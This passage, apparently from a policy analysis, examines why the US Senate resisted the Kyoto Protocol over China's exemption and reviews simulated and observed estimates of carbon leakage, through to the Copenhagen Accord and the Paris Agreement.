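Much of the debate depended on projections for 2010 and 2015, which can now be checked. The outcomes in the table are rounded. The emissions outcomes cover only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, although some senators spoke of all greenhouse gases.

| Forecast in the debate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| China's emissions pass those of the United States by 2015 | China passed the United States in about 2006 |
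| China's emissions rise to 185 per cent above their 1990 level | Nearly 300 per cent above by 2015 |
| China burns 42 per cent of the world's coal in 2015 | About half |
| China's coal use rises by 111 per cent from 1995 to 2015 | It nearly tripled |
| American coal use rises by 22 per cent from 1995 to 2015 | It fell by about a sixth |
| The American share of world emissions falls to 10 per cent by 2010 | About 17 per cent |

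If anything, the senators underestimated how much China's emissions would grow. This supports Byrd's argument that a treaty without China would fail to control emissions. But none of this growth was leakage from an American target, because the United States never accepted one. The predictions of job losses cannot be checked against what happened, because they depended on limits that never took effect.

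### From Kyoto to Bush's letter

In October 1997 Clinton announced that he would seek to return American emissions to their 1990 level, but that the United States would take on binding obligations only with "meaningful participation" by key developing countries. This was a conditional commitment, a promise to accept limits only if named others accept them too. It was looser than the Senate had asked for, because Clinton did not define "meaningful", while the Senate resolution required commitments that were specific, scheduled and part of the same agreement.

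The diplomats came home from Kyoto without any commitments from developing countries. Byrd wrote to Clinton on 16 December and advised him not to sign yet. In a speech on 29 January 1998 (Congressional Record, 1998), he told the Senate that the protocol met neither of the Senate's two conditions. He was certain about developing countries, and reported that China's answer to binding commitments had been an "unambiguous 'no'". His case on economic harm was weaker, since he also said that nobody clearly understood what the agreement would cost. The administration claimed that the true American target was about 3 per cent below 1990 levels rather than 7, after allowing for forests and for different base years for some gases, but Byrd had not seen the calculation. He said the United States would have to cut emissions to more than 30 per cent below what it would otherwise emit in 2008 to 2012.

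Byrd's speech was friendlier to the protocol than one might expect from the author of the resolution. He praised the negotiators for securing emissions trading, credits for projects in developing countries and the right to buy allowances from Russia, which would all make compliance cheaper. They had also obtained an exemption for fuel that armed forces use in multilateral operations under the United Nations, which addressed part of Hagel and Roberts's objection about security. He called the protocol "a work in progress". He objected to signing it on tactical grounds, because developing countries might conclude that Clinton had only talked tough, and hold out for longer.

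Byrd asked for binding limits on China, India, Mexico and other large emitters in the same 2008–2012 period, suited to each country's circumstances and introduced gradually. He also wanted the United States to encourage China to use the most efficient coal technology in the power stations it was planning. As a senator from a coal state, he had his own reasons to promote that technology, but he would hardly have proposed it for China if his main worry had been China's growing strength.

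After Kyoto, the administration sought the commitments from developing countries that the protocol lacked. As Hovi and colleagues recount, it proposed voluntary, indexed targets to China and several other developing countries. Under an indexed target, a country's permitted emissions rise as its economy grows. None agreed at first. Then, at the Buenos Aires conference in November 1998, President Carlos Menem announced that Argentina would voluntarily accept a binding target. The United States signed the protocol within 24 hours. American advisers spent the next year helping Argentina design a target tied to its emissions per unit of national income. China did not follow, and Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate.

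George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in a letter to senators in March 2001. He wrote that he opposed it because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and "would cause serious harm to the US economy". These objections repeat the Senate's two conditions of 1997 in almost the same words, and Bush cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus.

During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush opposed Kyoto but promised legislation to limit carbon dioxide, mercury, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide at home. As president he also dropped the carbon dioxide limits. China's exemption from Kyoto cannot easily explain that decision, because the promise had never depended on what China did. American power stations do not compete with Chinese ones, although higher electricity prices would have affected manufacturers that compete with Chinese firms. The reversal suggests that by 2001 cost and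 domestic opposition would have been enough to stop American limits even if China had accepted limits too.

### The interviews

American diplomats helped to write a treaty that the Senate had already said it would reject. Political scientists often describe international bargaining as a two-level game, in which negotiators have to satisfy one another abroad and their legislatures at home. On this theory, negotiators should not waste time on an agreement that a key country cannot ratify. To find out why the Americans did, Hovi, Sprinz and Bang interviewed 26 people who had taken part in the climate negotiations or followed them closely. Nine were German, eight Norwegian and nine American. Six of the American interviews took place in spring 2007, and all the others between May and December 2008.

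Each interview lasted between 40 and 60 minutes. The interviewers first asked an open question about why the United States had stayed out. Only then did they read out three explanations, in the same words each time, and ask for comments:

- Delegations at Kyoto thought that the Senate was bluffing.
- European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it.
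- The Clinton administration had given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that would make it look friendly to the climate.

The explanation about Clinton's image received the most support, especially from Germans and Americans. Several interviewees said the American delegation had held out for a target of no cut below 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it "to show more flexibility". One German said this convinced his delegation that the Europeans could strike a deal on their own terms. An American said Clinton benefited politically from being able to blame Congress. Others thought the explanation cynical and wrong. They pointed out that Clinton and Gore cared about the issue, that the White House had set up a task force to win over the public and industry, and that at The Hague in 2000 the administration was still trying to negotiate a treaty it could ratify.

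The idea of a bluff came second, and Norwegians favoured it most. One German recalled that people generally reacted to the resolution with "so what?", since parliaments pass resolutions all the time. Europeans also overestimated what a president could force through the Senate. But several interviewees doubted that anyone had misread a unanimous vote.

Most interviewees rejected the idea that Europe preferred a stronger treaty without the United States, and only the Germans gave it much support. Those who rejected it said that the Europeans had made large concessions to keep the Americans in, and that many people doubted the protocol could survive without them.

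These results deserve some caution because the interviewees were recalling events a decade old. By the time of the interviews, Gore had become famous for his climate campaign and everyone knew that Bush had rejected the treaty. The article gives no count of who agreed with what, so the ranking is its authors' judgement, which they call "probably fair". None of the American interviewees was a senator, though one worked for the Senate and another had done so before.

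For anyone interested in relative gains, a bigger limitation is that all three explanations address why the negotiators failed to accommodate the Senate's hostility, but not why the Senate was hostile. The interviews do show that officials thought commitments from China or other countries might have changed the outcome. One American said the administration had believed it could sway the Senate if major trading partners in the developing world took part. Another said the administration would not submit the treaty without such commitments, because the Senate would have shredded it.

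None of the 26 interviewees came from a developing country. Hovi and colleagues say they wanted to include some but lacked the time and money. If the United States rejected Kyoto because it would not contribute while others were free-riding, it matters whether China would have accepted limits in exchange for American ratification. Byrd reported that China flatly refused, though Argentina's offer shows that at least one exempt country was willing to compromise. Interviews with Chinese officials could have shown whether their refusal was final or a bargaining position.

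### What moved the senators

In a 2008 article, *The Kyoto Agreement and the Pursuit of Relative Gains*, Sevasti-Eleni Vezirgiannidou interpreted the American refusal as a case of concern about relative gains. There is some evidence for this. Senators constantly complained that other countries would do better out of the treaty than the United States, and both the resolution and Bush's letter name China. If any concern about a competitor's advantage counts as a concern about relative gains, the Congressional Record is full of such concerns.

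That definition is too broad to be useful, because it covers every steelworker who might lose his job to a foreign mill. Very little in the debate suggests that the United States would have accepted the same terms for itself if China had gained less. Senators objected to allies that were exempt as well as to China, and even to allies that were going to accept limits. Byrd was willing to let China's emissions keep growing under a modest target, which would have left China with most of its advantage. Fears about competitiveness and the cost to the American economy explain far more of what people said, and concern about free riding explains nearly as much as those two.

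The disagreements behind the Senate's unanimous vote were probably mostly domestic. Some senators wanted a treaty that included developing countries, and others wanted no treaty at all. If China had accepted a target in 1998, the first group's demand would have been met, but the second group would still have objected because of their doubts about the science, the coal mines in their states and their dislike of the United Nations. Just over a third of the Senate can block a treaty, so the second group did not need to be a majority. Its size is unclear because senators had no reason to reveal what they would accept when the vote was unanimous.

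The speeches don't show whether the senators would have supported a treaty if China had met their condition, partly because the senators were also bargaining. Murray and Murkowski both said that the resolution would strengthen the American negotiators' hand, and Byrd said the same in 2003. A senator who hoped to extract concessions from China had good reason to sound less flexible than he was. A senator who wanted no treaty had equally good reason to talk about fairness and set a condition that he expected China to refuse. Both could have given the same speech, and only China's acceptance would have shown the difference between them, but China refused.

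## How much carbon leakage economists predict and observe

At a leakage rate of 12 per cent, a cut of 100 million tonnes in rich countries raises emissions elsewhere by 12 million tonnes, so the world total falls by 88 million. At a rate of 100 per cent, the world total would not fall at all. Senator Ford claimed that the developing world would more than make up for cuts in rich countries, which implied a rate above 100 per cent.

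Economists first estimated the leakage rate by simulating climate policies, and later by looking for leakage from policies governments had adopted. Nearly all their estimates are well below 100 per cent, but they vary widely, partly because emissions can move abroad in several ways and no method captures them all.

### How emissions move abroad

A carbon price of $50 a tonne adds $100 to the cost of a tonne of steel if making it emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide. A mill that passes this cost on will lose some customers to foreign mills, which burn more coal to supply them. Aluminium smelters, which run mainly on electricity, can lose customers too, because a carbon price on power stations raises their electricity bills. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2018), calls this shift in output "operational leakage" and distinguishes it from "investment leakage", in which companies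 change where they add capacity. Investment leakage is slower and harder to notice. A steelmaker may, for example, run its German furnace until it wears out and then build the replacement in Turkey.

Emissions also leak through the price of fuel. Measure fuel by the carbon dioxide it releases, and suppose the world burns 1,000 million tonnes' worth, half of it in regulated countries, which then cut their use by 100 million. The price falls. If producers extract 1 per cent less for every 1 per cent fall in price, and foreign buyers burn 0.5 per cent more, the market balances once the price has fallen by 8 per cent. Producers then extract 80 million tonnes less and foreigners burn 20 million tonnes more, so the leakage rate is 20 per cent. In general,

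leakage rate through fuel prices = (m × d) ÷ (s + m × d)

Here m is the unregulated countries' share of world fuel use, d is the percentage by which they burn more when the price falls by 1 per cent, and s is the percentage by which producers then extract less. If s doubles, the rate falls from 20 to 11 per cent. If producers extract the same amount at any price, s is zero and the rate is 100 per cent, because the unregulated countries burn every tonne that the regulated countries give up.

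Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, simulated climate policy in the European Union and found that more emissions leak through the fuel market than through lost competitiveness, unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and fuel demand only weakly. By contrast, the OECD paper *Is there a case for carbon-based border tax adjustment?* attributes leakage from small groups of countries mainly to lost sales rather than to cheaper fuel. Böhringer and Rosendahl's result seems more plausible, because the formula gives a higher rate for a small group than for a large one. A small group barely moves the world fuel price, but its own cut is also small, and m is close to 1 because nearly all fuel buyers are outside the group.

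The difference matters politically, because a senator who cares only about jobs can ignore leakage through fuel prices.

A carbon price can also lower emissions abroad. If it leads a Swedish steelmaker to develop a hydrogen furnace that becomes cheap enough, Indian mills may buy it even though they pay no carbon price. Fullerton, Karney and Baylis (2011), in *Negative Leakage*, described a less obvious effect. An industry that pays a carbon tax replaces fuel with equipment, which draws capital away from untaxed industries, so they shrink and emit less. In their simple two-sector model, this could outweigh ordinary leakage. Carbone (2013), in *Linking Numerical and Analytical Models of Carbon Leakage*, added the effect to a larger model and found that it reduces leakage but is weaker than the forces that raise emissions abroad.

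### How a simulation produces a leakage rate

Most simulations use a computable general equilibrium model, which is a set of equations for what every industry in every region buys, sells and burns. Economists choose how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices, then set the remaining numbers so that the model reproduces data from a single year. Next, they impose a carbon limit on some regions and solve for the new prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions in the regions without a limit divided by the fall in emissions in the regions with one.

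The advantage of this method is that nothing else changes, such as a recession starting or a trade agreement being signed, so the limit must have caused the whole rise. The drawback is that the result depends on responses that the economists chose. One of the most important is how readily customers switch between home and foreign versions of the same good, which economists call the Armington elasticity. If home steel becomes 5 per cent dearer than foreign steel, an elasticity of 2 means that home sales fall by about 10 per cent relative to foreign sales, and an elasticity of 4 means a fall of nearly 20 per cent. *A Model of the Model* (Karney, Fullerton and Baylis, 2025) identified seven separate determinants of leakage in a single result, which suggests how hard it is to see why two models disagree.

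*The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) reports an Energy Modeling Forum comparison that tested how much leakage estimates depend on the choice of model. According to the Kiel Institute, twelve models took part. All used the same base data and simulated a coalition of developed countries acting alone to cut world emissions by 10 per cent. The leakage rates ranged from 5 to 19 per cent, with a mean of 12 per cent.

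In the same runs, the policy reduced output in the coalition's energy-intensive, trade-exposed industries by 2.8 per cent on average, while output in those industries rose elsewhere. World income fell by between 0.13 and 0.63 per cent, before counting any benefit from a milder climate. Countries outside the coalition also lost income as a group, but only about a third as much as the coalition. That group includes oil exporters, who lose income when rich countries buy less fuel, so we can infer little about China in particular from the average. Still, these results give little support to the fear that exempt countries would grow rich at America's expense.

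If 5 to 19 per cent of a cut leaks, the formula from the theory of treaties modestly lowers what a country should be willing to pay for it. A country that gains $10 from each tonne kept out of the atmosphere should pay up to $8.80 to cut a tonne if 12 per cent leaks, and up to $8.10 if 19 per cent does. Leakage in this range justifies a slightly lower target but hardly justifies doing nothing.

### The results above 100 per cent, and the new ones near 60

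One well-known simulation supports Ford, though it appeared eight years after he spoke. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, calculated leakage rates as high as 130 per cent, at which climate policy in rich countries raises world emissions. Babiker assumed a few large firms that respond to one another's decisions and whose costs per tonne fall as they grow, whereas standard models assume many competing firms and treat German and Chinese steel as slightly different products. Under Babiker's assumptions, a firm in an unregulated country that gains some orders can produce more cheaply, so it gains more orders and may end up with most of the industry.

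The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, gives the range of Babiker's results as 25 to 130 per cent, depending on the assumptions. It attributes the high figures to increasing returns to scale, strategic behaviour by firms and the assumption that products are identical, and cites other studies of real-world conditions that make such outcomes unlikely. That judgement looks right for industry as a whole. But Babiker's assumptions are not absurd for aluminium ingots or ordinary steel bars, where buyers care mostly about price and large plants have lower costs. His result is better read as a warning about a few products than as a forecast of overall leakage under a treaty.

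In the newest systematic review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) analysed 217 estimates from 25 simulation studies with comparable rates. The rates run from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent, more than twice the mean of the Energy Modeling Forum's runs. They warn against treating the mean as typical of any one scheme. Their sample mixes global models with models of a single industry or a regional electricity market, and studies that used general equilibrium models gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than the rest. Earlier reviewers had found that general equilibrium models give higher rates, so this difference depends on which studies are in the sample.

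Leakage also depends on how many countries take part. In the statistical analysis by Chen and colleagues, covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowers the estimated leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) puts leakage at about 70 per cent if Denmark acts alone, with large differences between sectors. *The Global Trade and Environmental Effects of Carbon Border Tariffs* (2026), which models ten world regions, gives 59 per cent for the European Union's emissions trading system without a charge on imports, which would still leave about two fifths of the emissions cut intact. That rate is unusually high for a group of 27 countries, and it shows that the newest models still disagree.

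Paroussos and colleagues, in a 2015 study cited in Chen and colleagues' review, simulated European climate policy and found that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined. China makes so many energy-intensive goods that if it had the same limits, buyers would have few other places to move their orders. This is a reason, separate from China's power, to want it in a treaty. But the figure is for European policy and a much more industrial China than the one senators discussed in 1997, when the effect would have been smaller.

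### Trade in embodied carbon after Kyoto

By the late 2000s economists could look for leakage in trade statistics. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, described their study as the first to evaluate Kyoto's leakage using observed data rather than a model. They measured embodied carbon, the carbon dioxide emitted in making a traded good, including its parts and materials. They calculated it from trade flows, each country's input-output tables (which record what industries buy from one another) and emissions per unit of output. Their data covered 12 sectors in 38 countries from 1995 to 2005, and 26 of the countries had ratified Kyoto. Aichele (2013) later extended the work to 40 countries and to 2007.

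They used a gravity equation, the standard statistical model of trade, in which two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if trade between them is costly. They essentially tested whether a country's imports of embodied carbon from countries without targets rose more than the equation would otherwise predict after it accepted a target. In the published version, they found that these imports rose by about 8 per cent and that the carbon embodied in each dollar's worth of imports rose by about 3 per cent. They concluded that Kyoto had caused leakage.

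The 8 per cent is the rise in carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets. People sometimes misread it as a leakage rate, which is that rise in tonnes divided by the cut in the importing country's own emissions. Suppose a country imported 50 million tonnes of embodied carbon from countries without targets. An 8 per cent rise would add 4 million tonnes. The leakage rate would be 10 per cent if Kyoto led the country to cut its own emissions by 40 million tonnes, but 50 per cent if it led to a cut of only 8 million.

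Related work is more worrying. A country's carbon footprint is all the carbon dioxide emitted, at home or abroad, in making what its people consume. Felbermayr (2018) reports that Kyoto reduced emissions inside the countries with targets but did not affect their footprints. Read literally, this means that imports of carbon replaced everything the countries had cut, which is close to what Ford predicted. But a modest fall in footprints could easily have gone undetected, because a footprint includes emissions all over the world, many of which have nothing to do with Kyoto.

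Another difficulty is that countries chose whether to accept targets, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected trade. The footprint analysis therefore uses ratification of the treaty on the International Criminal Court to predict which countries accepted targets. Governments that ratify one treaty tend to ratify others, and joining the court should not itself affect trade. The method works only if court members and non-members had similar economic histories in those years apart from Kyoto. Many of the members were European, and China's exports grew enormously after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. If this growth affected Europe more than other importers, the method would count some of it as leakage.

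The data also end in 2007, before Kyoto's limits took effect for 2008 to 2012. Some early effect is possible, because governments had begun to prepare and European emissions trading started in 2005. But an 8 per cent rise in embodied carbon before the limits applied still seems large, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one estimate.

### Emissions trading, multinational firms and investment

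The European Union's emissions trading system requires power stations and factories to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. It allows a more direct test of leakage than Kyoto does because researchers know which plants it covers. Chen and colleagues pooled studies of this system and of similar ones in China, Japan and the United States, after discarding studies with a medium or high risk of bias. A positive number in the table points to leakage. The effects are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared across rows, and none of them is a leakage rate.

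| Where researchers looked for leakage | Studies | Average effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions shifted within a company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment in places without a carbon price | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

According to the review, researchers studying trade in goods measure trade flows in both money and carbon content, and test whether they changed for goods whose makers face carbon costs. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no leakage in European manufacturing. Most other researchers found none either, and thought that recessions, demand and electricity prices affected trade far more than carbon prices did. The exception is Wang and Kuusi (2024), who used newer OECD data on the carbon embodied in imports and found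 a small amount of leakage from the European system.

A multinational company could avoid the carbon price without losing customers by moving production from its European plants to its plants elsewhere. Dechezleprêtre and co-authors (2022) examined multinational companies' emissions inside and outside the European Union and found no significant evidence of such shifts. Shifts should be more likely in these companies, because they already own plants in both places and can move production more cheaply than a company that has to build abroad. Researchers did find such shifts in China, where regional pilot schemes led companies to move emissions to sister firms outside the pilot regions. But in Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama, companies also cut emissions at plants that the schemes did not cover.

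The evidence of leakage is clearest for investment. Within about three years, companies in the Chinese pilots put more investment into regions and countries without carbon trading, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. European companies did something similar, especially in industries that trade a lot and have little heavy equipment tying them to one place. But several of these studies count subsidiaries, which can't be converted into tonnes of emissions because a new subsidiary may be just a sales office. One study also found that investment leakage was small overall. The evidence shows that companies consider carbon prices when they decide where to expand, but not how much of the emissions cut is lost as a result.

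Some of the highest estimates of leakage are for electricity. One group of modellers calculated leakage of 45 per cent for California's scheme, because the state can replace its own power with power from its neighbours. Another group estimated a rate of 42 per cent and warned that it might exceed 100 per cent after counting the coal that the United States exports instead of burning. Electricity crosses the border between two American states much more easily than steel crosses an ocean, so these figures are a poor guide to leakage through the steel trade with China. The point about exported coal applies more generally, because it is another example of the fuel-price effect.

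### The newest estimates from trade and plant data

Two OECD working papers come closest to measuring an actual leakage rate. In one, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu used a gravity model for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. They estimated how stricter climate policy changed domestic emissions and emissions embodied in imports. The leakage rate for each sector in each country is the change in import emissions divided by the change in domestic emissions. The median rate is about 3 per cent and the mean is 14 per cent. Carbon taxes and emissions trading raised both the volume of imports and their carbon intensity. Subsidies for clean technology and direct regulation tended to make imports cleaner.

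The gap between the median and the mean is more informative than either figure, because it suggests that a few leakage rates are much higher than the rest. For example, if eight industries had leakage of 3 per cent and two had leakage of 58 per cent, the median would be 3 per cent and the mean 14 per cent, as in the study. Hemmerlé and colleagues find rates well above the typical one in basic metals and in small economies that trade a lot. Misch and Wingender (2021), at the International Monetary Fund, had also concluded that rates differ between countries and could be larger than existing estimates suggested.

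The other paper, the OECD's *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, uses satellite observations to help estimate the carbon price that individual aluminium, cement and steel plants paid in 140 countries. A rise of $1 a tonne cut emissions at cement and steel plants by 1.3 per cent on average. A "back-of-the-envelope" calculation in the paper suggests that leakage through trade offset about 13 per cent of these cuts. At a steelworks that emits a million tonnes, a $10 rise would cut emissions by about 130,000 tonnes, and about 17,000 tonnes would reappear abroad. The 13 per cent estimate is rough but reassuring, because these are among the industries where one would expect the most leakage.

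### Did free allowances hide the problem?

Critics of the European evidence say that it comes from a policy that spared exposed industries most of the cost. During the system's first three phases, governments gave generous free allowances to the industries most exposed to foreign competition. The mill in the earlier example emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. At $50 an allowance, it pays $100 per tonne of steel if it has to buy them all. If the government gives it 1.8 allowances per tonne of steel, it pays only $10, and foreign mills are much less of a threat. It still saves $50 for every tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, so it still has a reason to cut emissions.

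The protection is weaker if the number of free allowances does not depend on output, because the mill could then make less steel, sell its spare allowances and let foreign producers supply its customers. Some European companies received more allowances than they used, and the carbon price was low for years. According to a report on the system's third phase that the UK government published, a low price makes the system's effects hard to separate from everything else in the economy. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing policies?*, make the same point about the older research in general, which found little leakage at historically low prices.

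This objection is largely right about the early European studies. They show that a low carbon price with free allowances did not drive industry abroad, but not what a high price without free allowances would do. The true leakage rate could still be low. A higher price increases both the emissions cut at home and the emissions that leak abroad, so the rate can stay the same even if the leaked tonnes double. In the simulations that Chen and colleagues reviewed, higher carbon prices were not associated with higher leakage rates. The investment leakage in China at $5 a tonne also suggests that a low price is not enough to prevent leakage, and that factors other than price explain much of the difference between schemes.

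The objection also weakens the case for Kyoto less than it weakens the studies. The protocol set national totals and let each government decide how to meet them. An American government worried about its steelmakers could have given them free allowances and made larger cuts elsewhere, such as in power stations. The government would have lost the revenue from selling those allowances, and other industries would have had to do more. But leakage in Europe was small partly because of policy, and the United States could have done the same.

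The European Union is now phasing out free allowances for these industries as it introduces a charge on the carbon in imports, which is a harder test of whether leakage stays small. Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz (2026) point out that the charge will not help European exporters, who will pay more for carbon and still have to compete in markets with weaker climate policies. If leakage remains small among exporters over the next decade, the objection will be much weaker.

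### Where the two methods agree

The average simulated leakage rate in the Energy Modeling Forum's comparison is 12 per cent, and the OECD's studies of actual trade give averages of 13 and 14 per cent. These figures agree partly by coincidence, because the simulated rates include leakage through fuel prices, while the observed ones cover only trade in goods. When rich countries burn less coal, its price falls for everyone, so comparing importers or factories with one another cannot reveal the effect. If Böhringer and Rosendahl are right that most leakage occurs through the fuel market, total leakage is probably higher than the trade studies suggest.

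Predictions and observations conflict on investment. In most simulations, capital cannot move between countries, which rules out leakage through investment, the kind that researchers have observed most consistently. Some modellers include the effect of new technology, but the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed contain no observed estimates of it, probably because inventions take many years to spread. These two omissions bias the figures in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

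Total leakage from a treaty among most rich countries seems likely to be between 10 and 30 per cent. A small country acting alone should expect more. Leakage would reach 100 per cent, making a treaty useless, only under unusual assumptions or if fuel supply hardly responded to price. Senators who said that limits on rich countries would achieve nothing because emissions would move elsewhere were almost certainly wrong about the average, though those who named particular industries had a stronger case.

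### The industries and places that lose

Steel, aluminium and other basic metals are the most clearly exposed to leakage, because making them takes a lot of energy and buyers can get much the same product elsewhere. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance* attributes three quarters of the observed leakage to metals, machinery and transport equipment. Cement is just as carbon-intensive, but it is heavy and cheap, so a plant beside a port faces more competition from imports than one a few hundred kilometres inland. Makers of basic chemicals are also exposed, but drug companies compete on their patents and are barely affected by the price of carbon.

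Clausing et al. (2025) simulated carbon taxes on aluminium and steel, two industries in which China is the dominant producer. Without a matching charge on imports, a tax in the regulated markets reduces world supply and raises world prices. In most cases, producers and consumers in those markets, taken together, lose, while an untaxed foreign producer can sell at the higher price. EconPol (2025) used a trade model of more than 150 countries or regions and found that ambitious climate policy imposes no substantial cost on the European Union's economy as a whole, and that the worldwide damage it avoids far exceeds its cost.

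These results are compatible. For example, a country might cut its emissions by 100 million tonnes, with 80 million coming from power stations, cars and buildings, where there is no leakage, and 20 million from metals, where leakage is 50 per cent. Emissions abroad would then rise by 10 million tonnes. The national leakage rate would be 10 per cent, and an economist would call the policy a success. But the metals industry would lose orders to foreign producers, and half of the environmental benefit of its cuts would be lost.

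The losses may be even more concentrated within an industry. A 2.8 per cent fall in output, the average in the Energy Modeling Forum's runs, could mean that each of a hundred identical mills makes slightly less, or that three close and the other 97 carry on as before. A town with one of the three loses its main employer, and cheaper electricity or a growing battery industry in another state does little for a 55-year-old furnace worker. Leakage studies measure tonnes, trade and investment, so they don't show how often this happens. They also miss some local losses altogether. If a coal mine in West Virginia closes because American power stations have switched to gas, its closure would count towards the emissions cut rather than the leakage.

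## After Kyoto: pledges by all countries and charges on imported carbon

In 1997, two of the senators' main objections were that China had no emissions limits and that foreign factories would not pay for their carbon. China has made climate pledges since 2009, and in January 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and a few other goods. If China's exemption caused the American resistance, the pledges should have weakened it, and if the difference in carbon costs was the cause, a border charge should make limits easier to accept. Neither change is a reliable test of these explanations, because over the same years China became a much stronger rival and American parties moved far apart on climate.

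### From Copenhagen to Beijing

Allan's *Politicization Conflicts in Global Climate Governance* reports that after Bush rejected Kyoto, European governments still hoped for binding targets for the United States, China and India. At Montreal in 2005, they pushed for a two-year dialogue on long-term cooperation. The American delegation left the negotiations on this dialogue because it feared that new commitments would be discussed. A government that objected mainly to China's exemption had some reason to stay, since new commitments might have covered China too.

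Kyoto's limits ran only to 2012, and governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow. A month earlier, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* (Lieberman, 2009). Lieberman argued that the 1997 resolution was still American policy and ruled out any treaty that exempted China. A Chinese emissions target would not have met his other objections. He estimated that a climate bill then before the Senate would cost $393 billion a year and eliminate over a million jobs, and he doubted that global warming was much of a problem.

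Obama negotiated the Copenhagen Accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and under it both rich and developing countries made pledges for 2020. The United States promised to cut emissions to about 17 per cent below their 2005 level if Congress passed the necessary law. China promised to emit 40 to 45 per cent less carbon dioxide per unit of national income than in 2005. Its total emissions could still grow. If its economy tripled, they would rise by 65 per cent even with a 45 per cent cut per unit of income. Senator Byrd had said in 1997 that he could accept a modest first commitment of roughly this kind, although he wanted it to be binding.

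The bill that Lieberman attacked is a better test than the accord because it dealt with both grievances at once. The House passed it 219 to 212 in June 2009. It gave free allowances to manufacturers exposed to foreign competition, and from 2020 it would have made importers buy allowances for goods from countries without comparable limits. By early 2010 China had also put its pledge in writing. Democrats held nearly sixty Senate seats, but their leaders still could not find the sixty votes that most bills need, and in July 2010 they gave up without holding a vote. The recession and an exhausting fight over health care contributed to the failure, but protection for exposed industries and a Chinese pledge were not enough to get the bill through.

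In November 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping announced their next targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and by then about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources. Mitch McConnell, who had asked for equal timetables in the 1997 debate and was about to become Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required the Chinese "to do nothing at all for 16 years". China's emissions could keep rising for years, but China did have to act. The White House estimated that it would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission capacity by 2030, nearly as much as the total generating capacity of the United States.

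A year later the Senate voted by 52 to 46, almost entirely on party lines, to overturn Obama's limits on carbon dioxide from existing power stations, his main means of meeting the American target. Obama vetoed the resolution. Competition with China was a weaker reason to oppose limits than in 1997, because American power stations do not compete with Chinese ones and China had by then submitted its pledge to the United Nations. Because the 1997 vote was unanimous, it was impossible to tell from it how many senators wanted no limits at all. The later vote gives a rough idea, though some of the 52 objected mainly to federal regulators acting without Congress. Other senators in 1997 were evidently sincere about their concerns over China. John Kerry, who spoke for the 1997 resolution, helped negotiate the Beijing announcement as secretary of state.

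### The Paris Agreement and the Senate's two conditions

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and the United States and China formally joined on the same day the following September. Each party submits a pledge, which the agreement calls a nationally determined contribution. As Allan explains, developed countries are supposed to pledge quantitative targets, while developing countries can submit plans or policies instead. The table compares the agreement with the Senate's conditions, dividing the condition on developing countries into four parts.

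| What the Senate asked for in 1997 | What the Paris Agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Commitments by developing countries | Every party must submit a pledge and pursue domestic measures to achieve it (Article 4.2) |
| New, specific and scheduled commitments | Every party must submit a new pledge every five years (Article 4.9), but chooses what to put in it |
| Commitments to limit or reduce emissions | Developed countries "should" cut their total emissions; developing countries "are encouraged" to move towards such targets over time (Article 4.4) |
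| The same compliance period | All parties pledge in the same cycle, but the first American target was for 2025 and China's for 2030, and nobody faces a penalty for missing one (Article 15) |
| No serious harm to the American economy | Each country sets its own target, and can leave on a year's notice once three years have passed (Article 28) |

Paris came close to meeting the resolution's first condition as Byrd interpreted it, because he would allow each country a pace suited to its development. It did not satisfy Trent Lott's interpretation, which required the same regulations for all countries at the same time. The second condition was easier to meet than at Kyoto, because an American government that found its target too expensive could choose another.

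Critics reply that Paris was never a real test, because China's pledge was neither binding nor equal to the American one. China's pledge was indeed not binding, but neither was the American one. American negotiators had insisted on changing "shall" in a draft of Article 4.4 to "should", so that Obama could join without asking the Senate. A country that doubts its rival's promise risks little by making one it can abandon just as easily. Paris also differed less from Kyoto than it seems. Kyoto's targets were legally binding, but Canada left that treaty in 2011 without paying any penalty. According to Allan, rich countries' negotiators also set their own targets at Kyoto, writing them down in the final hours and handing the papers to the secretariat.

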